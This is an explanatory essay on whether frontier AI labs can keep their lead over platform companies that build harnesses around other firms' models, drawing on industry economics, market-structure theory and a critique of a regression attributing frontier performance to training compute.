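# Whether frontier AI capability is concentrated in a few labs, and whether system-level engineering can erode their lead

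## What is in dispute: leading models and the software around them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in the industry disagree about how long these companies can stay ahead of firms that build software around other companies' models. In May 2026, a Microsoft system that used only generally available models scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public test of reproducing known software flaws. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a few selected companies. Microsoft concluded in *Defense at AI speed* (2026) that the "durable advantage" lies in the system around the model.

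### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and code, cut into fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In reinforcement learning, developers then give the model problems, score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest when there is a checker, a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, as there is for arithmetic or for programs that must pass tests.

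Real recipes have more steps. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes how Microsoft trained its model MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft pretrained a base model on 30 trillion tokens, then put it through a "midtraining" stage on 3.55 trillion. It made several copies of the base model, trained each on a different speciality, and used these specialists to teach a single student model, which it then trained with reinforcement learning. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The teachers here were all Microsoft's own, but a follower can also distill a leader's model and so get some of the benefit of the leader's spending.

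Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, where N is the number of parameters used to process each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 80 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Training compute largely determines how many chips a developer must run and for how long, so arguments about who can afford to compete tend to become arguments about compute.

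Compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is, though, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told staff in October 2026 that the company's new base model, MAI-Base-2, beat the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider. Microsoft ran the comparison privately and only on base models, before reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about finished products. It does illustrate that two companies can use very different amounts of compute to get similar results.

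Most frontier labs keep their models' weights private. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the developer sets the price and can limit or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further, and the developer can't take the weights back. Large open-weight models are still expensive to run because they need a lot of hardware.

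### What a harness does

A model on its own only produces output from input. The harness, often called a "scaffold" or "wrapper", is the software that turns it into a working system. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, the harness manages access to tools such as a command line or a search engine, which text the model receives, memory between steps, prompts and written instructions for particular jobs, calls to other models, and procedures that generate several answers and pick among them.

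Suppose a system repairs bugs in a program. When a user reports a fault, the harness gives the model the report and a list of the program's files, and the model outputs a request to open one of them. The harness adds that file's contents to the next input. The model then proposes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the harness gives the model the error message and the model tries again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. Someone who writes a better search tool, or adds a second model to criticise the proposed change, may raise the success rate without training anything. System-level engineering means raising performance in this way, by improving the harness and the combination of models.

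Nobody, therefore, ever tests a bare model on tasks like these. GeekWire pointed out in its account of the May result that Mythos Preview ran inside its own agent framework. Microsoft's system combined several models and Anthropic's entry used one, but both relied on software around the models, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the difference came from that software.

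### Labs and platform companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models. A platform company is a large technology firm that sells software or cloud services to many customers and can build AI systems on its own or other firms' models. Its products are part of its customers' daily work, which may not be true of a lab's. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, describes Microsoft as the owner of the place where employees work, developers build, and data and permissions are kept.

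One firm can hold both roles. Google's DeepMind division trains the Gemini models, and Google also sells cloud computing and office software. Microsoft is also moving into model development. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, is building frontier models with self-sufficiency as the long-term mission, and in November the company announced another batch in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI that may be worth over $100 billion, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and uses them in its own products. Model developers have also moved into the surrounding software. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, a harness for programming.

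### The argument from scale

The case for a lasting lead starts from the observation that more training compute has improved models by fairly predictable amounts. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June keynote, puts this boldly. The speaker says that compute for frontier models has grown a trillion-fold over fifteen years, expects another thousand-fold increase in the next few, and concludes that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." If that is right, only firms that can pay for each successive increase in compute can compete at the top.

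On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Mowshowitz judges Anthropic to be profitable, but even a profitable lab has to keep raising or earning money on that scale. This is why there is interest in which lab goes public first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) treats the race to list shares as a race for chips, data centers and talent.

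The need for scale implies that few firms can compete, but not that they will be the current leaders. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's lead over its rivals "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own buildout. Talent is no more secure an advantage, because researchers change employers.

A leading lab could extend its lead by using its new model before any customer can, to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next one. If each generation speeds up the work on its successor, a small lead in time becomes a faster rate of progress, and a rival with the same money still falls further behind. This is called "closing the loop". Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic's core business plan, with the company telling investors in a securities filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it.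 Anthropic's own account of its future therefore doesn't depend on its present scale being enough.

Gundlach and colleagues grant that good harnesses could let cheap models compete with expensive ones, but they think greater concentration is more likely, because a lab can train its model inside its own harness and adjust the harness to suit the model, while an outsider who cannot retrain the model can't do both. They also expect good harnesses to get more expensive as firms spend compute on improving them. They call this speculation and say their data cannot show that Anthropic already gains from training its model and harness together.

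### The argument from systems

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the opposing case most fully. In a September 2026 podcast interview, reported at length in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), he compared closed models to Windows and open ones to Linux, and argued that the open ones keep the closed ones in check. Without that check, in his view, model makers would take all the profit and firms that build applications could not survive.

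By December the argument had shifted to how much capability a task needs. Nadella (2026), in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, observes that models are already good enough for many well-defined office tasks, so a better one adds little. The example is a system for processing trade claims at the consumer-goods company Unilever. Unilever and Microsoft began with a frontier model, built a benchmark from the task and collected records of the work. They then tuned open-weight models until these scored about as well as the frontier model on that benchmark, at a fraction of the cost.

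I take that case to be the strongest part of the argument, and it is also narrower than it looks.

The team needed a frontier model to get started, and Nadella's general advice is to begin with the most capable model available and look for cheaper substitutes later. The example involves work of fixed difficulty and provides little evidence about tasks that no current model does well.

For harder work, the claim is that combinations of models beat single models. Nadella points to GitHub Copilot Fusion, a Microsoft coding assistant that divides a job among several models, and says that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked it first in its index of coding agents. Microsoft also says that trying a new model in its security system takes one configuration change, and that everything a customer has built around the old model carries over. The owner of such a system would benefit from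 every lab's progress without depending on any one lab.

However, a portable harness that improves every model equally doesn't change their ranking, and the lab with the best model can build or buy a good harness too. To hold an advantage, a platform company needs something the lab can't copy. Microsoft is relying on its data and customers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes the company's store of security signals and past attacks as "Our deepest advantage", ahead of the harness. For other businesses, Microsoft would like to host what RCPmag's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) describes as a learning system that holds a firm's own expertise, so that the firm can replace the underlying general model and keep what it has learned.

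Nearly everyone who makes this argument has something to sell. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) treats models as a commodity and promotes Messer's own networks. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* notes that Microsoft's own models lagged the competition and that Nadella's tone has changed. In March 2025 Nadella said that models were "getting commoditized", but in a June 2026 essay worried that a few models would capture all the value. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because suppliers of a true commodity can't capture all the value. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) reads the June essay as fear that OpenAI and Anthropic will take everyone's business, including Microsoft's. Having something to sell doesn't make an argument wrong (Ojha thinks Nadella is probably right), and a share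 prospectus is also written to sell something.

### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: who has the best model, who has the best system for a given task, and who earns the profit.

Which model is best is a question of general capability. Relevant evidence would come from tests that give rival models equally good harnesses and are repeated over time to show how long followers take to catch up. Microsoft's May score does not provide this evidence, because its system relied on other companies' frontier models for much of its work.

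The best system can differ from task to task. Useful evidence therefore comes from comparing whole systems on the same task at known cost, and from experiments that change the harness but keep the model, or change the model but keep the harness. Nadella suggests that customers try replacing the underlying model. If the results collapse, the business depends on that model. The same test applies to the claim that system-level engineering can erode the leading labs' advantage. If a system keeps its score with a much weaker model, most of its performance came from the harness.

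Profit depends on bargaining power as well as quality, so the relevant evidence is prices, margins, how readily customers switch, and whether labs withhold their best models from the firms that build on them. Open-weight rivals could hold prices down so far that the lab with the best model earns little from it. A platform company with the best system could lose its margin if a supplier raises prices or launches a competing product. Even if the labs earned most of the profit, Microsoft would receive part of it through its stake in OpenAI.

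## Economic theory: does the cost of training favour a few firms?

A developer pays to train a model once, before it has any customers (a fixed cost), and pays to serve it each time someone uses it (a running cost). A large fixed cost favours firms with many customers, because they can spread it over more sales. In the extreme case, a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than any two could. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the formal condition, taken from the economist William Baumol: C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, however two firms divide Q into Q₁ and Q₂.

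### Spreading the cost of training

In an invented example, training a model costs $2 billion, serving it costs $1 per million tokens, and customers buy 10¹⁵ tokens, or a billion lots of a million. A single firm serving the whole market spends $2 on training for every million tokens it sells, so its average cost is $3 per million. If four equal firms share the market, each pays for its own training run but sells only a quarter of the tokens, and the average cost rises to $9. The gap is much smaller in a market ten times the size.

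| Market (tokens) | Firms | Training, per million tokens | Serving, per million tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 | $8.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.80 |

The three extra training runs cost $6 billion in both markets. They triple the industry's total cost in the small market, from $3 billion to $9 billion, and raise it by half in the large one, from $12 billion to $18 billion. Baumol's condition holds in both cases, so on a strict reading growth never ends the natural monopoly. But growth makes duplication cheap enough, relative to the total, that customers may gladly pay for it to have a choice of suppliers.

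Goldstein and Salib's title is therefore a little too strong. They estimate that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion for serving OpenAI's users and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. These figures are a good reason to think that several labs can survive, but they don't refute Baumol's condition. Goldstein and Salib also point out that once a factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. This argument applies poorly to AI, because the owner of a trained model can add capacity by copying it onto more chips.

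A firm must charge at least its average cost to break even, but competition can push the price below that. Suppose customers regard the four models as identical. Each firm gains by undercutting the others until the price reaches the $1 running cost, and no firm recovers the $2 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A firm that expected this would not enter against an established rival. Several labs can coexist only if their products differ, customers are slow to switch, or investors will cover the losses for a while.

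Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. They added that one general model can plan a holiday or check a program for errors, so a firm that has paid for it can enter many markets at little extra cost. They expected very few firms to produce the most capable models, and intense competition among producers of less capable ones, which require fewer chips and less experienced engineers. They thought a single producer would be best on grounds of cost alone.

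Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Users who compared answers from the top two models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered running costs, a situation they likened to Bertrand competition. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place on a leaderboard of user preferences within 17 months of its founding, so the cost of training had not kept out a founder with enough money.

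Korinek and Vipra still worried about concentration, but the question was now when it would happen. Many online platforms of the early 2000s went through years of crowded, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. As frontier models get more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether it would grow faster than costs.

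### Why a growing market may not bring in more firms

Labs choose their training budgets with their rivals in mind, whereas the discussion so far has treated the cost of training as fixed. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) bases a theory of concentration on this difference. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. When technology determines the sunk cost, a larger market has room for more firms. Sutton calls the cost endogenous when firms decide how much to spend to attract customers, for example on advertising or research. If buyers will pay for quality, and quality requires upfront spending, firms in a larger market spend more, which can leave no room for additional firms.

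Extending the invented example shows how. If the price is $5 per million tokens, $4 is left after serving costs. The small market then yields $4 billion to pay for training, enough for two firms that spend $2 billion each. The market ten times larger yields $40 billion. If a training run still costs $2 billion, that market could support up to twenty firms (fewer in practice, since competition would push the price down). But if the leading firms have raised their budgets to $20 billion each, there is again room for only two.

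Firms would spend more on training in a bigger market because quality is worth more there. Suppose another $1 billion of training would win a firm an extra tenth of all sales. In a market with $4 billion in sales, that tenth brings in $400 million, so the firm would lose money. In a market with $40 billion in sales, it brings in $4 billion, and a rival that doesn't match the spending loses customers.

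Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of the theory's predictions in other industries. The lowest levels of concentration were higher where firms competed through this kind of spending, and those levels fell more slowly as markets grew.

How far the theory applies to AI depends on how much a firm gains from spending more. In a later book, Sutton called this quantity alpha, which Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* describes as the power to leverage research and development. Alpha would be high if a better model won customers across most uses. It would be low if any decent model could do the work most customers had, as Nadella says of many office tasks. Both can be true in different parts of the market, so firms might keep raising their budgets to compete for the hardest work while many firms share the routine work.

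Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute to train frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. They leave open whether costs or revenue will grow faster, but on Sutton's account the two should tend to rise together, because expected revenue justifies the budget.

The evidence so far counts against using Sutton's theory to predict an early monopoly. The OECD, the economic research body of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each tends to stay in that group for only a few months. This doesn't clearly refute the theory, because it concerns how many firms can cover their costs in the long run, and investors are still funding some of these eight.

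Recent formal work has not settled the matter. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how a lab should spend its training budget, but it assumes the lab has no competitors. It also assumes that each further improvement in quality is worth less to buyers, which would restrain even a monopolist's budget. In Sutton's theory, spending escalates because firms compete, and the paper leaves competition to future work.

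### How long a lead has to last

A lab that spends heavily to be first has a limited time to earn the money back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lab with the best model earns an extra $300 million a month for the four months it takes a follower to match it. The lead brings in $1.2 billion, which is $800 million too little if training cost $2 billion.

The lab would break even if its lead lasted six and two-thirds months, or if the training run cost $1.2 billion. It would also break even if half the extra income continued after the follower caught up, because customers had built their work around the model. The remaining $800 million would then arrive in a little over five more months. This calculation also leaves out whatever the lab earns from having a model as good as the others, which is nothing under Bertrand competition but could be a lot otherwise.

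Goldstein and Salib think the time for earning such money will stay short because rivals can follow cheaply. Their first reason is that better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that this cost halves every eight months. At that rate alone, a $2 billion training run would still cost about $1.4 billion four months later and about $1.2 billion after six.

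Their other, more important reason is that model performance follows a power law in training compute, so a follower who accepts a slightly worse model can save a great deal. If a model's error were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error about 12% higher. Many customers wouldn't notice, but others might notice a lot, especially if they give a model long jobs in which small mistakes accumulate. The price a leader can charge depends on how many customers would notice a lot.

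Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose V3 model outperformed GPT-4 in late 2024 after a training run that cost just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's recipe. Their reply seems fair, but GPT-4 was about 21 months old by then. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of matching it would already have fallen from $100 million to around $16 million. DeepSeek spent much less than that, but V3 was still slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time, which is the model a leader would have charged extra for.

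A leader can also try to delay the follower. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a theoretical market in which an established developer and a possible entrant compete to supply a firm that builds products on their models. The established developer can keep the entrant out by limiting how open its first model is or by committing to a low fee, but only limiting openness lets it keep charging a monopoly price. If entry is cheap enough, even complete secrecy won't keep the entrant out. The paper does not fit the thresholds between these cases to data, so we can't use it to determine which case applies to real labs.

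### The "no moat" memo and a recent reply

The best-known argument that no lead can last is a memo by a Google researcher that leaked in 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note disagreeing with it. In business, a moat is whatever protects a firm's profits from its rivals.

The memo came two months after the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked. Volunteers were improving the model for about $100 a time with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One version, Vicuna, cost $300 and seemed to match Google's chatbot Bard in a test that the researcher called suspect. The researcher concluded that giant models were slowing Google down, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable.

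Vipra and Korinek answered a few months later that barriers at the frontier were real. They cited experiments in which small models trained to imitate larger ones did well on general questions but lacked the larger models' breadth and depth. The memo's arithmetic is also weak because the $100 paid for adjusting a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense, so somebody still had to pay the fixed cost. The memo correctly predicted that capable free models would keep coming, but wrongly predicted that customers would stop paying for other models.

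Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, concedes most of what the memo's admirers say. Any given level of capability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within three to four months. Nicolas replies that a lab only has to stay ahead, not defend any particular model. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models at a median interval of eight weeks, so by the time a follower matches one model, customers are paying extra for its successor. Nicolas also notes that the price premium for closed models grew during 2026, which is hard to explain if they have no advantage.

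This changes the payback calculation, but a lab still has to recover its training costs. A lab that always stays ahead earns the extra $300 million every month, or $3.6 billion a year. That would pay for a $2 billion training run every six or seven months, but a run every eight weeks would cost $13 billion a year. On these numbers, a lab can afford to stay ahead only if most releases cost far less than a full training run, as they might if it keeps its base model and repeats only the reinforcement learning.

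Nicolas also cites readings of Anthropic's share prospectus that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%. On these figures, Anthropic sells well above its running costs, so it at least has escaped Bertrand competition. But gross margin excludes the cost of training, so a lab could have a high gross margin and never recover what it spent on its models. Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic is profitable overall is more relevant.

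### Complementary assets

Even if a lab stays ahead, other firms may collect the profit. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) examines why innovators often earn little from their inventions while customers, imitators and other firms do well. Teece argues that an invention rarely makes money without complementary assets, such as distribution, service, factories or data. When imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns those assets. This is the theoretical case for platform companies, which already own them.

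Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, give the example of synthetic insulin. The patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

In an invented AI example, an office assistant earns a platform company $100 a year per user when it runs on the best available model and $90 when it runs on an open-weight one. The platform company will pay at most $10 more for the best model, however much it cost to train. If the lab that built it pulls further ahead and the open-weight version earns only $60, the lab can charge up to $40 more. The platform company's share depends on how good the second-best model is, so it has a reason to support open-weight models even if it never uses them. Korinek and Vipra explain Meta's decision to give away its Llama models partly in this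 way. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models cost it little and helped the people who make content for its platforms.

Teece's result requires easy imitation, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that frontier models are easy to imitate. They think that patents matter little but that secret weights, undisclosed training data and craft knowledge protect the leading developers fairly well. They still expect concentration, with newcomers confined to building applications on the leading firms' models, much as app developers depend on the owners of smartphone operating systems. A firm needs several of the complementary assets they list, including computing infrastructure and private training data, to build a frontier model at all. Their argument therefore favours large technology companies that train their own models, such as Google, more clearly than it favours a company that relies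 on other firms' models.

Google is also the awkward case. As Goldstein and Salib point out, in 2017 it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computing power to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. They relied partly on money from large technology companies, so the assets mattered, but owning them was not enough to secure the profit.

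Labs can acquire complementary assets too. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack*, they have begun to do so by embedding their products in large customers' businesses and deliberately making it costly to switch. A lab that sells finished products competes with the firms that build on its models, and it may gain by serving them badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) works out when this is profitable, including when the lab gives rivals worse access without changing its prices. The paper's economic model has one dominant supplier, whereas businesses in April 2026 could choose among three major ones. A platform company that gets poor service from one lab can move to another if the other lab's model is nearly as good.

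## Statistical studies: how much of the lead comes from compute

Sutton's alpha, the amount a firm gains by spending more on research, is hard to observe directly. Statistical studies estimate part of it by comparing the compute used for different models with the models' scores. If compute explains most of the difference in scores, a firm with a small budget will stay behind however good its engineers are, but if methods explain most of it, the firm can catch up by inventing or copying better ones.

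*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. It covers 809 models, most of them open-weight, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Both claims can be mostly right because they concern different quantities over different periods.

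### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues take each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and estimate this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where y is the model's score after a correction for lucky guesses. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which gives log-odds of ln(4), or about 1.39. Log-odds suit exam scores because no score can exceed 100%, so the same improvement raises a middling score much more than a high one.

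On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. β is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. δ takes one value for each of three release periods, so it captures industry-wide improvements. ν takes one value for each of ten major developers and for groups of smaller ones, and it represents the "secret sauce", whatever lets a firm do consistently better than others with the same compute. The remainder, ε, is the gap between a particular model's result and the result predicted from its compute, release period and developer.

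The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. This raises a score of 50%, which is odds of 1, to about 69%, and a score of 90% to only about 95%.

To compare methods with compute, Mertens and colleagues convert each effect into a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount. For shared progress, this factor is 10^(δ/β). In the last period δ is 0.69, which gives a factor of 7.5, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 67%. Together, all the improvements that spread through the industry in about two years therefore raised scores slightly less than a tenfold increase in compute would have.

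Developers differ by more than that. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's factor is 2.3, Microsoft's is 60.5, and Nvidia's is slightly higher than Microsoft's. Models from the same firm also vary widely. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

One of the study's two methods for dividing the credit is a Shapley decomposition, which estimates how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The factors overlap, so a factor's contribution depends on when it enters the equation. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developers alone explain 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first but only 20 if it enters second. The Shapley method averages over every possible order, so compute gets 30 points and developers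 get 20. This splits the overlap fairly, but it can't show which factor caused the overlap.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation by this method. Differences between developers explain most of another 21%, and the equation leaves the remaining 47% unexplained. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%, still well below 80%.

The larger number comes from looking only at the best models. Mertens and colleagues add up the terms of the equation for the top scorer in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top scorer in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. The change between the two models is easier to interpret than either share.

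| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (the score rises from 30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which alone would have raised the score by more than it did rise. The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model of its size than Llama 2 was for a Meta model.

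Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Google's Flan UL2 needed 10^23.1 operations to score above 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as many. This comparison overstates the reduction, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down and retraining a model with 15 billion parameters, and the 10^21.4 operations cover only the retraining.

For a firm with a hundredth of the leader's compute, the equation predicts a score of about 54% where the leader gets 85%. If the smaller firm had Microsoft's factor of 60 and the leader had no secret sauce of its own, the smaller firm would score about 83%. But Microsoft's factor probably reflects its Phi series of small models, which were trained partly on text generated by larger models. The data don't include the compute used to generate that text, and the study doesn't show that the same efficiency carries over to a frontier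 model.

### Problems with the estimate

The frontier result depends heavily on how much the largest models gain from compute, and the study's appendix suggests they gain less than average. For the 61 largest models from major developers, β is 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that value, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly two thirds. Shared progress would be equivalent to using about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. A sample of 61 models is too small to estimate these numbers precisely, but these models are the most relevant to a claim about the frontier.

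OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. The figure of 10^27.6 operations comes from an outside website, LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates are very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would account for 2.1 points at the original slope, or 1.3 points, about half of the total, at the slope for large models.

As a check, the study drops all 16 models that rely on this website. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model, and compute accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 points it gains over Llama 2. (The paper's table gives the total as 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison.) However, the study's compute figure for V3 appears to be about 18 times too high. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with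 37 billion parameters and the study's figure of 10^25.8 with 671 billion. After this correction, compute accounts for only about 0.5 points. DeepSeek's developer factor of 2.3 is probably too low for the same reason.

The data also provide very little information about the labs at the center of the dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have too few models to qualify for the list of major developers and are included because of their prominence. OpenAI's estimated compute factor is about 10, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to more than 500, which is too wide to tell whether OpenAI uses compute better than a small developer does.

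The main result rests on a single benchmark, but a repeat with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, gave similar results. In the repeat, compute accounted for 73% of performance at the frontier, shared progress had the same effect as 11 times the compute, and the spread between models from the same firm grew to 186-fold.

Compute and methods also tend to improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The firms that bought more chips each year also hired more researchers and collected better data. The developer term captures only a constant advantage, so if a firm's methods improved as its training runs grew, β would include some of that improvement.

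A more serious problem is the exclusion of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before they answer. Mertens and colleagues exclude ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute measure omits most of reinforcement learning and all of the compute that a model uses while answering. They note in a footnote that including them leaves the Shapley shares unchanged but makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. The exclusion is reasonable given the data, but it removes the most important new method of the period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in pace from April 2024, roughly when such models arrived.

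### The same pretraining, a better model

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs measure it before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect whatever reinforcement learning adds.

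*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese report on the post, gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
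| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable. Within OpenAI, o3 scores 22 points higher on capability than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, the best model in the regression data, had a clearly lower loss than o1 but scored below it. OpenAI released o1 before GPT-4.5, so o1, which the regression leaves out, had already passed the frontier that the regression measures.

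These cases show that a firm's spending on pretraining is a poor guide to how good its finished models are. The extra capability may still have been expensive. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and a reasoning model costs more to run because it writes much more text for each answer.

According to the post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic has confirmed these totals include reinforcement learning. If the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, Anthropic surpassed that model with less than a fortieth of the compute. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The best models may therefore still be the ones that used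 the most compute.

Many firms could pay for a run of that size. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A platform company can easily afford this, so if Kaplan is right, the final training run isn't what keeps Microsoft behind.

### Why compute can matter so much and still not decide who leads

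In the regression, the compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9 points of log-odds. Over a range that wide, almost no other factor could matter as much. But the firms at the frontier differ much less in compute. If one lab trains with three times as much compute as another, it gains only 0.4 points, enough to move a score from 50% to 59%. The 41-fold spread between models from the same firm corresponds to 1.3 points, enough to move a score from 50% to 78%. Compute can therefore explain why GPT-4.5 is far better than Llama 2, but it explains little about which of two well-funded labs is ahead.

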